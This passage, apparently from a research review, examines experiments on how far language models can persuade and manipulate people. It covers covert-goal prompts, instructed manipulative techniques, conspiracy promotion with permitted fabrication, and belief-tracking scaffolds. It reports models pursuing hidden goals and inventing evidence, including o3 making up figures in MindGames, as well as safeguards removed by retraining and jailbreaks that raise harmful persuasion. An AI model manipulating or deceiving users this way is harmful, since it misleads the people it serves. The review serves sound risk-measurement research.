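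Tactics may also make manipulation easier to notice. In the financial task, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the tactics agent mentioned signs of influence in their comments, compared with 5 of 38 for the agent with only the hidden goal and none for the neutral agent. The gap between 11 and 5 could be chance, but noticing manipulation can make it much less effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who talked to a manipulative agent moved 15.3 points towards its objective, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out its manipulative tactics during the conversation.

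Lists of tactics have looked more useful in tests without human participants. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) also used 11 psychological strategies, and found that prompting for certain ones substantially increased persuasion, although no strategy was best in every subject area. The same model was both the persuader and the listener in that test. A language model may be more easily persuaded by a recognisable strategy than a person would be, so these gains are weak evidence of how the same list would affect people.

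### Telling Gemini to use manipulative techniques

Google DeepMind tested more than 40 times as many people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements.

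About a third of the participants, the control group, read six cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. In the non-explicit steering condition, the system prompt gave Gemini a covert goal of promoting one side and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the explicit steering condition, the prompt gave it a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques.

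The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale towards the promoted side. For people who already leaned that way, they counted it as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. The study's counts work out as follows, with asterisks where the two prompts differed significantly:

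| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal plus techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
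| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The instruction to use manipulative techniques made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes, all of them beliefs rather than actions. Before rounding, though, the prompt with techniques was ahead on all twelve, on some by only a fraction of a point. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but this pattern fits a small advantage better than none.

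On policy, the study was large enough to rule out a big effect. The techniques raised the rate of flipped beliefs by about 4 points (±6) and petition signing by 1.5 points (±4). An increase of more than about 10 points in flipped beliefs, or more than 5 or 6 in signatures, is therefore unlikely.

The largest gain was in health, where the techniques added 14 points to flipped beliefs. But the two prompts also differed in that only one told Gemini not to deceive. Participants in the health studies also rated the version without the techniques as much less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, against 3.3) and less helpful (2.7 against 3.2). In policy and finance, the two versions' ratings were much closer. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics made Gemini stick closely to the information in its prompt. If the manipulative prompt loosened that restraint, Gemini may have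 become more persuasive mainly because it was a better conversation partner.

The health results are also harder to interpret because the control group's cards were persuasive. These cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed beliefs more than the policy or finance cards did. This is partly why Gemini without the techniques strengthened beliefs less often than the health cards did.

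Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants mostly did not differ significantly. These comparisons pool results from the cards and both versions of Gemini, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tests as a whole, but not that manipulative techniques work better in one country than in another.

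### Why more manipulation did not bring more persuasion

In the policy study, the prompt with techniques more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but did not detectably change outcomes. The judge model that looked for the eight techniques was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts but only 57% accurate on harder cases labelled by other people. These errors make the exact rates doubtful but are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between the two prompts. Akbulut and colleagues did not count techniques in the finance and health studies, so no one knows whether the gains in belief there came with more manipulation.

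Several things could explain why propensity rose without efficacy. About 70% of Gemini's policy replies contained none of the eight techniques even when the prompt asked for them, so both versions consisted largely of ordinary argument. The techniques may also have offset one another. Blaming an out-group and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were correlated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less. Fear, guilt and blaming an out-group were the three most common techniques. These correlations don't establish causation, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The yes-or-no outcomes could also have hidden small shifts, since someone who went from 60 to 75 counted as unchanged.

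*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different model. 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, on subjects such as loneliness or investing, under prompts with and without a hidden incentive. The researchers scored every conversation with detectors that earlier studies had built to recognise deception, manipulation or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far the person's belief moved. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation seemed, had a correlation of only 0.14.

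Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the person's new rating from the conversation and the old rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, and adding the person's demographics and personality scores did not consistently help. The detector results mostly concern the size of the change in either direction, so a person the chatbot put off counted the same as one it persuaded. The study also can't show what tactics add to a hidden goal, because its manipulative prompts supplied both. Even so, it gives little reason to think that a scaffold that produces more manipulative language will change more minds.

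### Prompting models to promote conspiracy theories

A prompt can also determine whether a model tells the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a model that argued for or against it. Only people with initial ratings between 25 and 75 took part. In three studies the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, and in the other it required accurate and truthful arguments.

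To separate attempts from success, the researchers used a judge from Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, which checks whether a model tries to persuade at all. When the models had instructions to promote the theory, the results were:

| Model and prompt | Attempted to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
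| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The version of GPT-4o without safeguards was retrained, so it differs from the standard model in its weights, not its scaffold. Removing the safeguards made little difference, and the gap of under two points could be chance. Standard GPT-4o already tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so there were almost no refusals for the retraining to remove.

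On average, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. Arguments against the theories reduced belief by 12.1 points without safeguards and by 12.9 with them. These are before-and-after changes, because none of the studies had a control group that discussed something unrelated, though Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such groups barely changed. A second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims reversed the increases in belief, leaving participants believing the theory less than they had at the start.

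The effect on what people would say in public was also much smaller. In the study of the four newer models, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Claude and Grok each raised belief by more than 20 points, but they raised the share who would post in favour of the theory by only about 9 percentage points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Arguments against the theories lowered that share by 24 percentage points on average.

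### What the accuracy instruction changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by more than 60%, while its arguments against them remained about as effective. The two prompts were tested in separate studies, so participants weren't randomised between them, and their average ages differed by about 11 years. But if the participants in the later study had been harder to persuade in general, the arguments against the theories should have been noticeably less effective too.

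Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be +4.55, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points: (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852. The accuracy instruction therefore lowered the average by about 4 points by making the attempts less effective and by a little over 3 by making them less frequent. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the missing attempts, but on these figures the weaker attempts mattered at least as much. The split is rough, because GPT-4o may have declined mainly when the theory was especially implausible.

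Fewer false claims may be only part of the reason the attempts were weaker. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost exactly the overall average. In the most accurate quarter under the accuracy instruction, it rose by only 5.1 points. The model may have added more context or sounded less certain when it had to be truthful. Each of these groups contained fewer than 100 people, and the researchers analysed them after seeing the results.

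The newer models also show no simple link between lying and persuading. The share of Gemini's claims that were false was more than twice Claude's, yet Gemini shifted people's beliefs less. This fits the political experiments, where false claims did not seem to persuade people any better than true ones. An instruction to be accurate reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it, because a model can also mislead with true but selective statements. Whoever deploys the model can also delete the instruction.

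### Willingness and skill

GPT-5.2's result shows how easily a test can measure willingness instead of skill. When the prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, so GPT-5.2 could evidently change people's minds. A test that reported only average success at promoting conspiracy theories would rank it as the least dangerous of the four newer models, but that ranking would hold only as long as GPT-5.2 declined to promote them.

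A different prompt might get more cooperation. Kowal and colleagues found that jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards, can make models try more often to persuade people on harmful topics. None of these experiments included a version of GPT-5.2 that complied, so its ability to promote conspiracy theories remains unknown.

Using a neutral agent as the baseline in the financial and emotional tasks raises a similar problem. The 30-point increase in harmful choices came from giving the model a goal that the neutral agent wasn't pursuing. The increase is a good measure of the harm a malicious operator could do with a short prompt. But it isn't evidence that the prompt improved the model's ability to manipulate, because that would require a baseline model that was already trying to manipulate.

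With that baseline, the experiments show that prompts can change which tactics a model uses and how truthful it is. They have not shown that a list of manipulative tactics makes a model more skilful. Sabour and colleagues could have missed a gain of ten percentage points, and their rating scales could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The information prompt's advantage in the political experiments was probably under a tenth of a standard deviation, so a list of tactics could help as much as that prompt and still have gone undetected. Akbulut and colleagues could detect smaller effects, and found some in finance and health, but only one of their prompts told the model not to deceive. An experiment that kept the goal and the honesty rule the same across prompts would need about 1,500 people per group to reliably detect a gain of five percentage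 points.

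## What a persuader gains from being told the target's beliefs

A belief tracker can only make a model more persuasive if its estimates are accurate and the model benefits from them. Two studies of a game called MindGames measured how much accurate estimates help. In one version, the persuader sees exactly what the target knows and wants, which is what a perfect tracker would supply. In the other, it has to find this out. The difference in success between the two versions is therefore roughly the most that better information about the target could add in this game.

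Moore, Cooper and colleagues introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), where they compared people with several language models. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), they tested OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, and then had people play the target.

### How the game works

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and prefers the proposal with the highest total score. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader wants.

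One of the scenarios is about ocean energy. The payoffs below are invented but follow the game's rules. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes all three attributes, so an increase counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. The target doesn't know the facts marked "hidden".

| Proposal | Energy production | Marine ecosystems | Coastal economy | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score with all facts |
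| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 (hidden) | 0 | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 (hidden) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. To win, the persuader should reveal that A increases energy production and that C harms marine ecosystems, which puts A ahead by 1 to 0. Disclosing everything fails because the target then learns about B's two advantages and chooses B. Praising only A also fails, because A and C would tie at 1 and a target that strictly follows the rules would keep its earlier choice.

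Which facts to reveal depends on the target's preferences. If this target disliked energy production, the fact about A would make A less appealing. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's preferences and knowledge, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, it has to ask about them or guess. A persuader that revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time. For the games against a program, the researchers set the chance benchmark slightly higher, at 10%.

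### A target that only facts can move

In Experiment 1 the target was a program that treated every fact it received about the proposals as true and always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked about its information or preferences, but gave neither unprompted. Flattery and appeals to authority had no effect on it. GPT-4o sorted the persuader's messages into facts and questions, and the program sent scripted replies.

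o3 won 6% of its games in the hidden condition and 65% in the revealed condition, with about 200 games in each. The human comparison came from the 2025 study, in which 124 people won 29% of 202 hidden games and 22% of 199 revealed ones. Information about the target thus turned o3 from a persuader no better than chance into one that won about two games in three, while people did no better with it.

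People may not have benefited because they played both versions in much the same way. They still asked 3.4 questions per game when the answers were on the screen. Moore and colleagues also suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions. Some participants never won, while others won every game.

Weaker models didn't benefit much either. In the 2025 study, when models could see everything the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and DeepSeek-R1 won about 70%, but GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 each won 20% or fewer. All five did badly when this information was hidden. The paper's comparisons imply that o1-preview won either about 10% or about 18% of those games, which was not reliably better than chance. A model that can't work out which two facts to reveal will gain little from even a perfect belief tracker, because the tracker doesn't choose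 the message.

In the hidden condition, o3 asked nearly as many questions as people did (4.7 per game, against 6.1) but disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3, against 2.5). It often disclosed them too early. In one published game about AI policy, o3 spent three messages telling the target, a program, that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. It then asked about the target's preferences and learned that the target disliked both outcomes. o3 next argued that A's effect on safety was more than three times as large as its other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, so the target ignored the argument.

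o1-preview had played in a similar way. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate climbed from zero after one message to 29% after eight, as they learned more about the target. The models were about as successful with one message as with eight.

### A hint, an example and a menu

If the models' main failing was that they didn't find out what the target wanted, a cheap scaffold might fix it. Moore and colleagues tried four variants of the hidden condition in 2025, with 20 games per model in each:

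- A reworded version described the target as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe".
- A hint suggested that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences.
- An example showed the model a complete, successful game.
- A menu replaced free text, so that at each turn the model had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing.

With the hint, o1-preview asked about everything it needed to know in more games, but it didn't win more often. The example raised its success rate from 20% with the ordinary version in this comparison to 60%, and the menu raised it to 80%. With only 20 games, the 95% interval around the 80% runs from about 58% to 92%. The gain is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions, in some cases in every game, but they didn't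 win more often.

With the menu, o1-preview did about as well as when it could see the target's beliefs. Part of the gain may have come from simplifying the task, because the menu listed the possible kinds of move and the model no longer had to write messages for GPT-4o to classify. The researchers ran the variants only on the earlier models, not on o3.

Moore and colleagues point out that people did better than the models when given identical instructions, and that their results describe models without prompts tuned to the game. That is a reasonable way to compare people with models. The score with the menu is more informative about what a model could do if someone else prompted it, since writing a menu takes little effort.

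### People in assigned roles

In Experiment 2, the targets were people instead of the program. Each target received a set of preferences and partial knowledge of the proposals, and earned a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those preferences. The game was otherwise nearly the same. The table gives success rates for all three experiments in the 2026 paper.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed | Difference in points | Games (hidden, revealed) |
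| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% | +59 | about 200 each |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% | −7 | 202, 199 |
| People, assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% | +15 | 43, 35 |
| People, assigned roles | People | 34% | 35% | +1 | 44, 62 |
| People, own opinions | o3 | 43% | 94% | +51 | 23, 18 |
| People, own opinions | People | 37% | 54% | +17 | 57, 48 |

Against people in assigned roles, o3 won half of the games in which the target's beliefs were hidden. It won 15 points more when it could see those beliefs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The margin of error is about 22 points either way, so the true gain could be anything from nothing to more than 30 points. Even the top of that range is well below the 59 points that o3 gained against the program.

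The small numbers are partly due to exclusions. The 152 participants played 413 games. Moore and colleagues dropped 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned preferences, which left 184. They had planned for 200 games per condition but, before looking at the data, cut the goal to 100 because too many people dropped out.

Excluding these targets leaves only people who applied their assigned preferences correctly from the start, and who may have been more careful than most, but including them can add people who already favoured the persuader's proposal. Adding the excluded games back reduced o3's estimated gain from being told the target's beliefs to about five percentage points for a persuader that would otherwise win half the time.

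o3 succeeded in the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. The targets often volunteered what they wanted, for instance by asking which proposal would do most for the environment. Moore and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the difference between the two conditions, because o3 was already good at choosing facts for a target whose preferences it knew.

The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. It would have made the choice o3 wanted in 2% of the hidden games, compared with 51% for people, and in 17% of the revealed games, compared with 66% for people. Seeing the target's beliefs seems to have helped o3 choose better facts, but people often made the choice it wanted even when the facts it disclosed would not have changed the program's choice.

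People almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so there is little sign that o3 talked them into bad choices. Across games with human and AI persuaders, the target made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of cases, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. One reason is that when proposals tied, the program kept its original favourite, whereas a person could switch to the persuader's proposal without losing anything. Some payoffs also included a proposal that was better for both sides than the target's first choice. Part of the difference between people and the program therefore comes from the program's failure to switch, rather than from people being swayed by rhetoric.

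### People's own opinions

In Experiment 3, the targets acted on their real preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders in the revealed condition saw the target's answers to a few related questions. They could now win by changing what the target cared about as well as what the target knew.

o3 won 10 of 23 hidden games and 17 of 18 revealed ones. Taken at face value, this gain of 51 points is almost as large as the gain against the program. But the researchers had again dropped many games, this time because the target's initial choice didn't match the preferences estimated from the survey. Of 422 games, they excluded 52 as unfinished and 224 for a mismatch. Among o3's completed games in the revealed condition, 65 of 83 were dropped.

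With those games included, the gain was no longer statistically significant. For a persuader that would otherwise win half the time, the estimated gain is about 15 percentage points, with a plausible range from a slight loss to a gain of about 30. Moore and colleagues call this the noisiest of the three experiments. Their finding that o3 beat human persuaders in the revealed condition is more robust because it was significant with and without the exclusions.

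### Does the benefit depend on the target?

Experiments 1 and 2 suggest that belief information matters greatly when the target is a program that only relevant facts can move, and much less when the target is a person who volunteers information and responds to other kinds of argument. The evidence is strong for the program but mixed for people. Experiment 2 and the small effect of personal data in AISI's political experiments fit this pattern, but Experiment 3 does not rule out a substantial benefit with people. Knowing exactly which outcomes a person cares about may be more useful than knowing their age, party and starting opinion.

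If people do need less tailoring, their willingness to volunteer information can't be the whole reason. Moore and colleagues point out that this information should have led persuaders to facts that would also have convinced the program, and it rarely did. o3 must have influenced people in other ways. In one game, it seemed to be changing a target's values when it argued that strict safety controls often hide problems.

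In the published conversations about ocean energy, o3 also made things up. It told people that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and that the risk to fish and birds was below 0.01% a year. The game's materials contain no such details. The program would have ignored them, but a person had no way to check them. The study's counts of disclosed facts don't cover these inventions, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

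o3 does not seem to have won simply by giving people more information. It disclosed more facts than human persuaders in every experiment, but the number of different facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with human targets, after controlling for condition, persuader type and message length. In Experiment 2, longer messages were associated with less success. This evidence applies only to facts about the proposals, not to the details that o3 invented.

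### Why o3 failed against the program

Moore and colleagues interpret o3's failure in the hidden condition as a lack of planning theory of mind, the ability to use an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. They think people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves. They acknowledge other possible explanations. o3 may have struggled to plan over several turns, retain enough information, or keep track of who knew what. It may also have been poorly suited to an unhelpful partner, or GPT-4o may have misclassified its messages.

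Misclassification probably explains little. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of 34 disclosures and 3 of 17 questions. Missed disclosures would lower success in both conditions, and human persuaders faced the same classifier. The partner's unhelpfulness is a more plausible cause. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people cooperate, and o3 did much better once its partners cooperated.

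o1-preview's result with the menu also bears on this. It could ask the right questions and use the answers when the format made asking an explicit option, so its difficulty seems to have been in recognising that it needed to ask. That looks more like a failure of planning, or a habit of arguing first, than an inability to reason about other minds. Moore and colleagues would disagree, because they consider knowing what to ask an essential part of theory of mind. The menu may have supplied that part for the model.

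Either way, a belief tracker that only recorded what the target had said would have been nearly useless against this program, which said almost nothing unless asked. A useful tracker would also have to record what was still unknown, such as whether the target liked energy production, and prompt the model to ask about it before disclosing anything.

### Whether newer models still need the help

The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and later models may need less help. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5, could give characters particular beliefs through actions alone. In a simulated hotel, for example, a model might have to make a guest believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could let the guest see the clock being put in the cupboard, send the guest out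 of the room, and then move the clock.

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform a group of 40 people, who had all passed two simple practice tasks. People's performance varied less from one setting to another. Every model and the human group did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating false beliefs were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about the same kind of situation. GPT-5 did about equally well at creating false beliefs and answering the questions.

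GPT-5 therefore has less trouble planning around known beliefs than the other models in that test. But the characters in these tasks had no hidden preferences and did nothing unless the model directed them, so the model could work out everything they believed from what it had let them see. The tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 was already strong. They don't test whether a model will find out something it hasn't been told.

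Many models still struggle to find out what others are hiding. In *SocialGym* (2026), nine of ten models did not reliably beat chance at spotting hidden opponents in at least one of six games with secret roles, although some of those models were very small.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) describes a more direct test, a guessing game in which 35 models tried to infer hidden personal facts. AISI lists models' ability to make such inferences among the main findings of two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. That fits the secret-extraction results Gausen reports.

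In a guessing game, however, the model's task is to find something out. The menu gave o1-preview a similar cue by making asking an explicit choice, and the model performed far better with it than without it. Success at guessing therefore suggests that a persuader could gather much of the information it needs if a scaffold told it to. It doesn't show whether a current model would do so without being told while trying to persuade someone. Researchers could test that by running the hidden condition of MindGames on current models with and without an instruction to ask first.

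## Having a model write down the other side's thoughts between turns

MindGames could tell a persuader what the target believed because the experiment controlled or measured those beliefs. Nobody can do that in an ordinary conversation, so a scaffold has to get the model to infer them. The simplest belief tracker has the model write a private note before each reply on what the other party seems to believe, want and feel.

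Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested the effect of having four small language models write notes on the other side's thoughts between turns. They also trained three of the models to write better notes, but only the effect of notes written without this training counts as uplift from a scaffold.

### Two agents with private goals

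The tests used Sotopia, a collection of social situations that two language-model agents role-play. Both agents can read the scenario, but neither can see the other's goal. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep. A judge model, here GPT-5-mini, then reads the transcript and scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. It also scores the effect on the relationship, from −5 to 5, and how much each agent learned, from 0 to 10. The full set has 90 scenarios and 450 conversations, and a hard set uses 14 scenarios that were difficult for GPT-4.

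The agent is prompted to write the note in five or six sentences, about half on its own state of mind and half on its partner's. A second model call, which includes the note, generates the reply.

To train ToMAgent, the researchers took the first few turns of existing Sotopia conversations and had the model write two different notes for each, then two replies for each note. They continued the conversation from each of the four candidates for up to four turns against a larger model, and a judge scored how well both agents did. They then fine-tuned the model on the notes and replies that scored best. The researchers simulated future turns only to make the training data, so ToMAgent doesn't do this while it is talking.

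The table gives the goal scores, averaged over the two agents in each conversation.

| Model and scenarios | No notes | Notes, no training | Trained on replies only | ToMAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all | 5.25 | 5.93 | 6.60 | 6.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.43 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, all | 6.11 | 6.67 | 6.88 | 7.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.88 |
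| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.70 | 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, hard | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 5.68 |
| GPT-5-nano, hard | 6.24 | 6.67 | – | – |

Notes alone added between 0.04 and 0.68 points, averaging a little under half a point. Training added about 0.7 points more for the three models that had it. The goal scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13 across three runs, so the gain of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from random variation, but the other gains are probably real for these scenarios. A different set of 14 hard scenarios might give different figures.

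Agents that wrote notes got on better with the other side and got somewhat more of what they wanted. The notes raised the relationship score more than the goal score in six of the seven rows. On the hard scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B's relationship score rose by 1.59 points and its goal score by 0.60.

### Selling a play without naming a price

In one published pair of conversations, Sophia wants a fair price for the rights to a play she wrote about her parents, and her friend Miles runs a production company with a limited budget. In the version without notes or training, Sophia asks for $50,000, Miles offers $40,000, and she suggests $45,000. He says he will talk to his team, and the conversation trails off without a deal.

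In the ToMAgent version, Sophia writes in her notes that Miles likes the play but is short of money. She proposes a few community showings before any larger production. Miles agrees, and they spend the rest of the conversation enthusing about the showings. Near the end, Sophia notes that she aims to "secure a fair price for the rights", but no message in the conversation mentions a price.

Hwang and colleagues rightly describe this exchange as more collaborative and solution-oriented. But Sophia's goal was to sell the rights, and in the first version she at least had an offer of $40,000.

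### What the judge's score shows

A higher Sotopia score means that a judge model, given the transcript and both agents' private goals, rated the agents' performance higher. These ratings are fairly consistent. When Hwang and colleagues had three other judge models rescore the hard scenarios, notes raised the goal score by 0.2 to 1.1 points for every combination of judge and model. Three people also checked the main judge's output on 25 conversations and found its reasoning about goals valid in 84% of them.

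The partner is a language model playing a part, and nobody measures what it believed before or after, so the result doesn't show that anyone's mind changed. Only 13 of the 90 scenarios are mainly about persuading someone, and in 36 of the 90 both agents can get everything they want.

The averaging matters more, because the score is the mean of the two agents' scores, and a compromise raises it just as much as one agent persuading the other. In the main comparison, either both agents wrote notes or neither did, whereas in a real campaign or fraud only the campaigner or fraudster has a scaffold.

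Hwang and colleagues ran a second set of conversations that comes closer to this. One agent wrote notes and its partner was a plain model, and the researchers swapped their parts in the scenarios so that neither always had the easier goal. When both agents were Qwen2.5-7B, the one with notes scored 4.35 on the hard scenarios. The pair averaged 5.27, so the plain partner must have scored about 6.2. That average is also no better than when neither agent wrote notes (5.26). The plain partner scored higher in every pairing, even when it was the smaller model.

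The researchers don't discuss this gap. They emphasise that ToMAgent improves the combined outcome, which it does in nearly every pairing. But two plain copies of the same model with the parts swapped should score about the same, so the gap suggests that writing notes made an agent more accommodating and left it worse off against a less accommodating partner. If so, the notes would make a persuader less effective.

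### Knowing what the other side wants, and giving it to them

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each had private priorities and was scored from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal. In some conditions, an agent's prompt included a ranked list of the other side's priorities, so the agent didn't have to infer them.

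When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. These averages exclude failed negotiations, which rose from 13% to 22% of the total. If those count as zero, the seller's average fell from about 0.39 to 0.31.

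The models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return, and the final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on either side's priorities. The two sides' combined score for completed deals still rose from 1.096 to 1.120, so that measure alone would have made the seller's list look helpful.

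Cosentino and colleagues also tried a scaffold aimed at this failure. Before every offer, each agent had to name something it would give up and something it wanted in exchange. When both sides were informed, the scaffold raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the completed deals more efficient.

### Thinking about the listener, or just thinking

Writing a note about the other party also makes a model reason more, which can help regardless of what the note is about. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) controlled for this, which Hwang and colleagues had not done. Its system lists three objections a listener might have to a claim, and a small separate program estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener holds each one. Han, Liu and You gave this information to five untrained models arguing with a simulated listener. As a control, they told the same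 models to think longer and more carefully. The scores are the listener's shift towards the claim, in points out of 100.

| Persuader | Plain prompt | Told to think longer | Given the listener's likely views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.44 | 8.73 | 8.18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.92 | 12.58 | 13.26 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.31 | 9.19 | 9.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.46 | 11.32 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 12.10 | 11.69 |

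Adding an estimate of what the listener thought gained these models about three quarters of a point on average, roughly the same as adding an instruction to think harder.

The estimates did help once a model was trained to use them. Han and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that work, and it then scored 19.19 with the estimates and 14.47 without them. Training with the listener's true views, obtained by asking the listener after every turn, brought practically no further benefit. The untrained models evidently couldn't use the information, so more accurate information would not have helped them.

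The score of 19.19 was measured against the same listener model that the persuader had practised on. Against a different one, Phi-4, the trained Qwen model scored only half a point higher than the untrained version, although a Llama model with the same training did transfer well. Simulated listeners can also be swayed by repetition alone. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested a program that only repeated that a claim was true, or false. Ordinary prompted models playing the listener shifted more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In a comparison of six persuaders, the repeating program ranked first with one simulated listener, second with another, and last with a third that updated an explicit network of beliefs.

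### An agent that estimates hidden traits

A scaffold can keep a numerical estimate of the other party and update it by a fixed rule, instead of asking a language model for a description. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. GLEE is a competition in which agents bargain, negotiate prices, and buy and sell products of uncertain quality against a shared pool of people and other agents. Arnold's agent chose its moves using formulas from game theory and used a language model to write the accompanying messages.

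In the bargaining game, two players divide a pot that loses value to each of them every round. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% per round, and one with 0.99 can afford to wait. The agent doesn't know its opponent's factor, so it starts with ten candidates from 0.5 to 0.99, all equally likely, with an average of 0.819. One update then works like this:

1. The opponent demands a share of the pot.
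2. For each candidate, the agent calculates the share that a player with that discount factor would have demanded.
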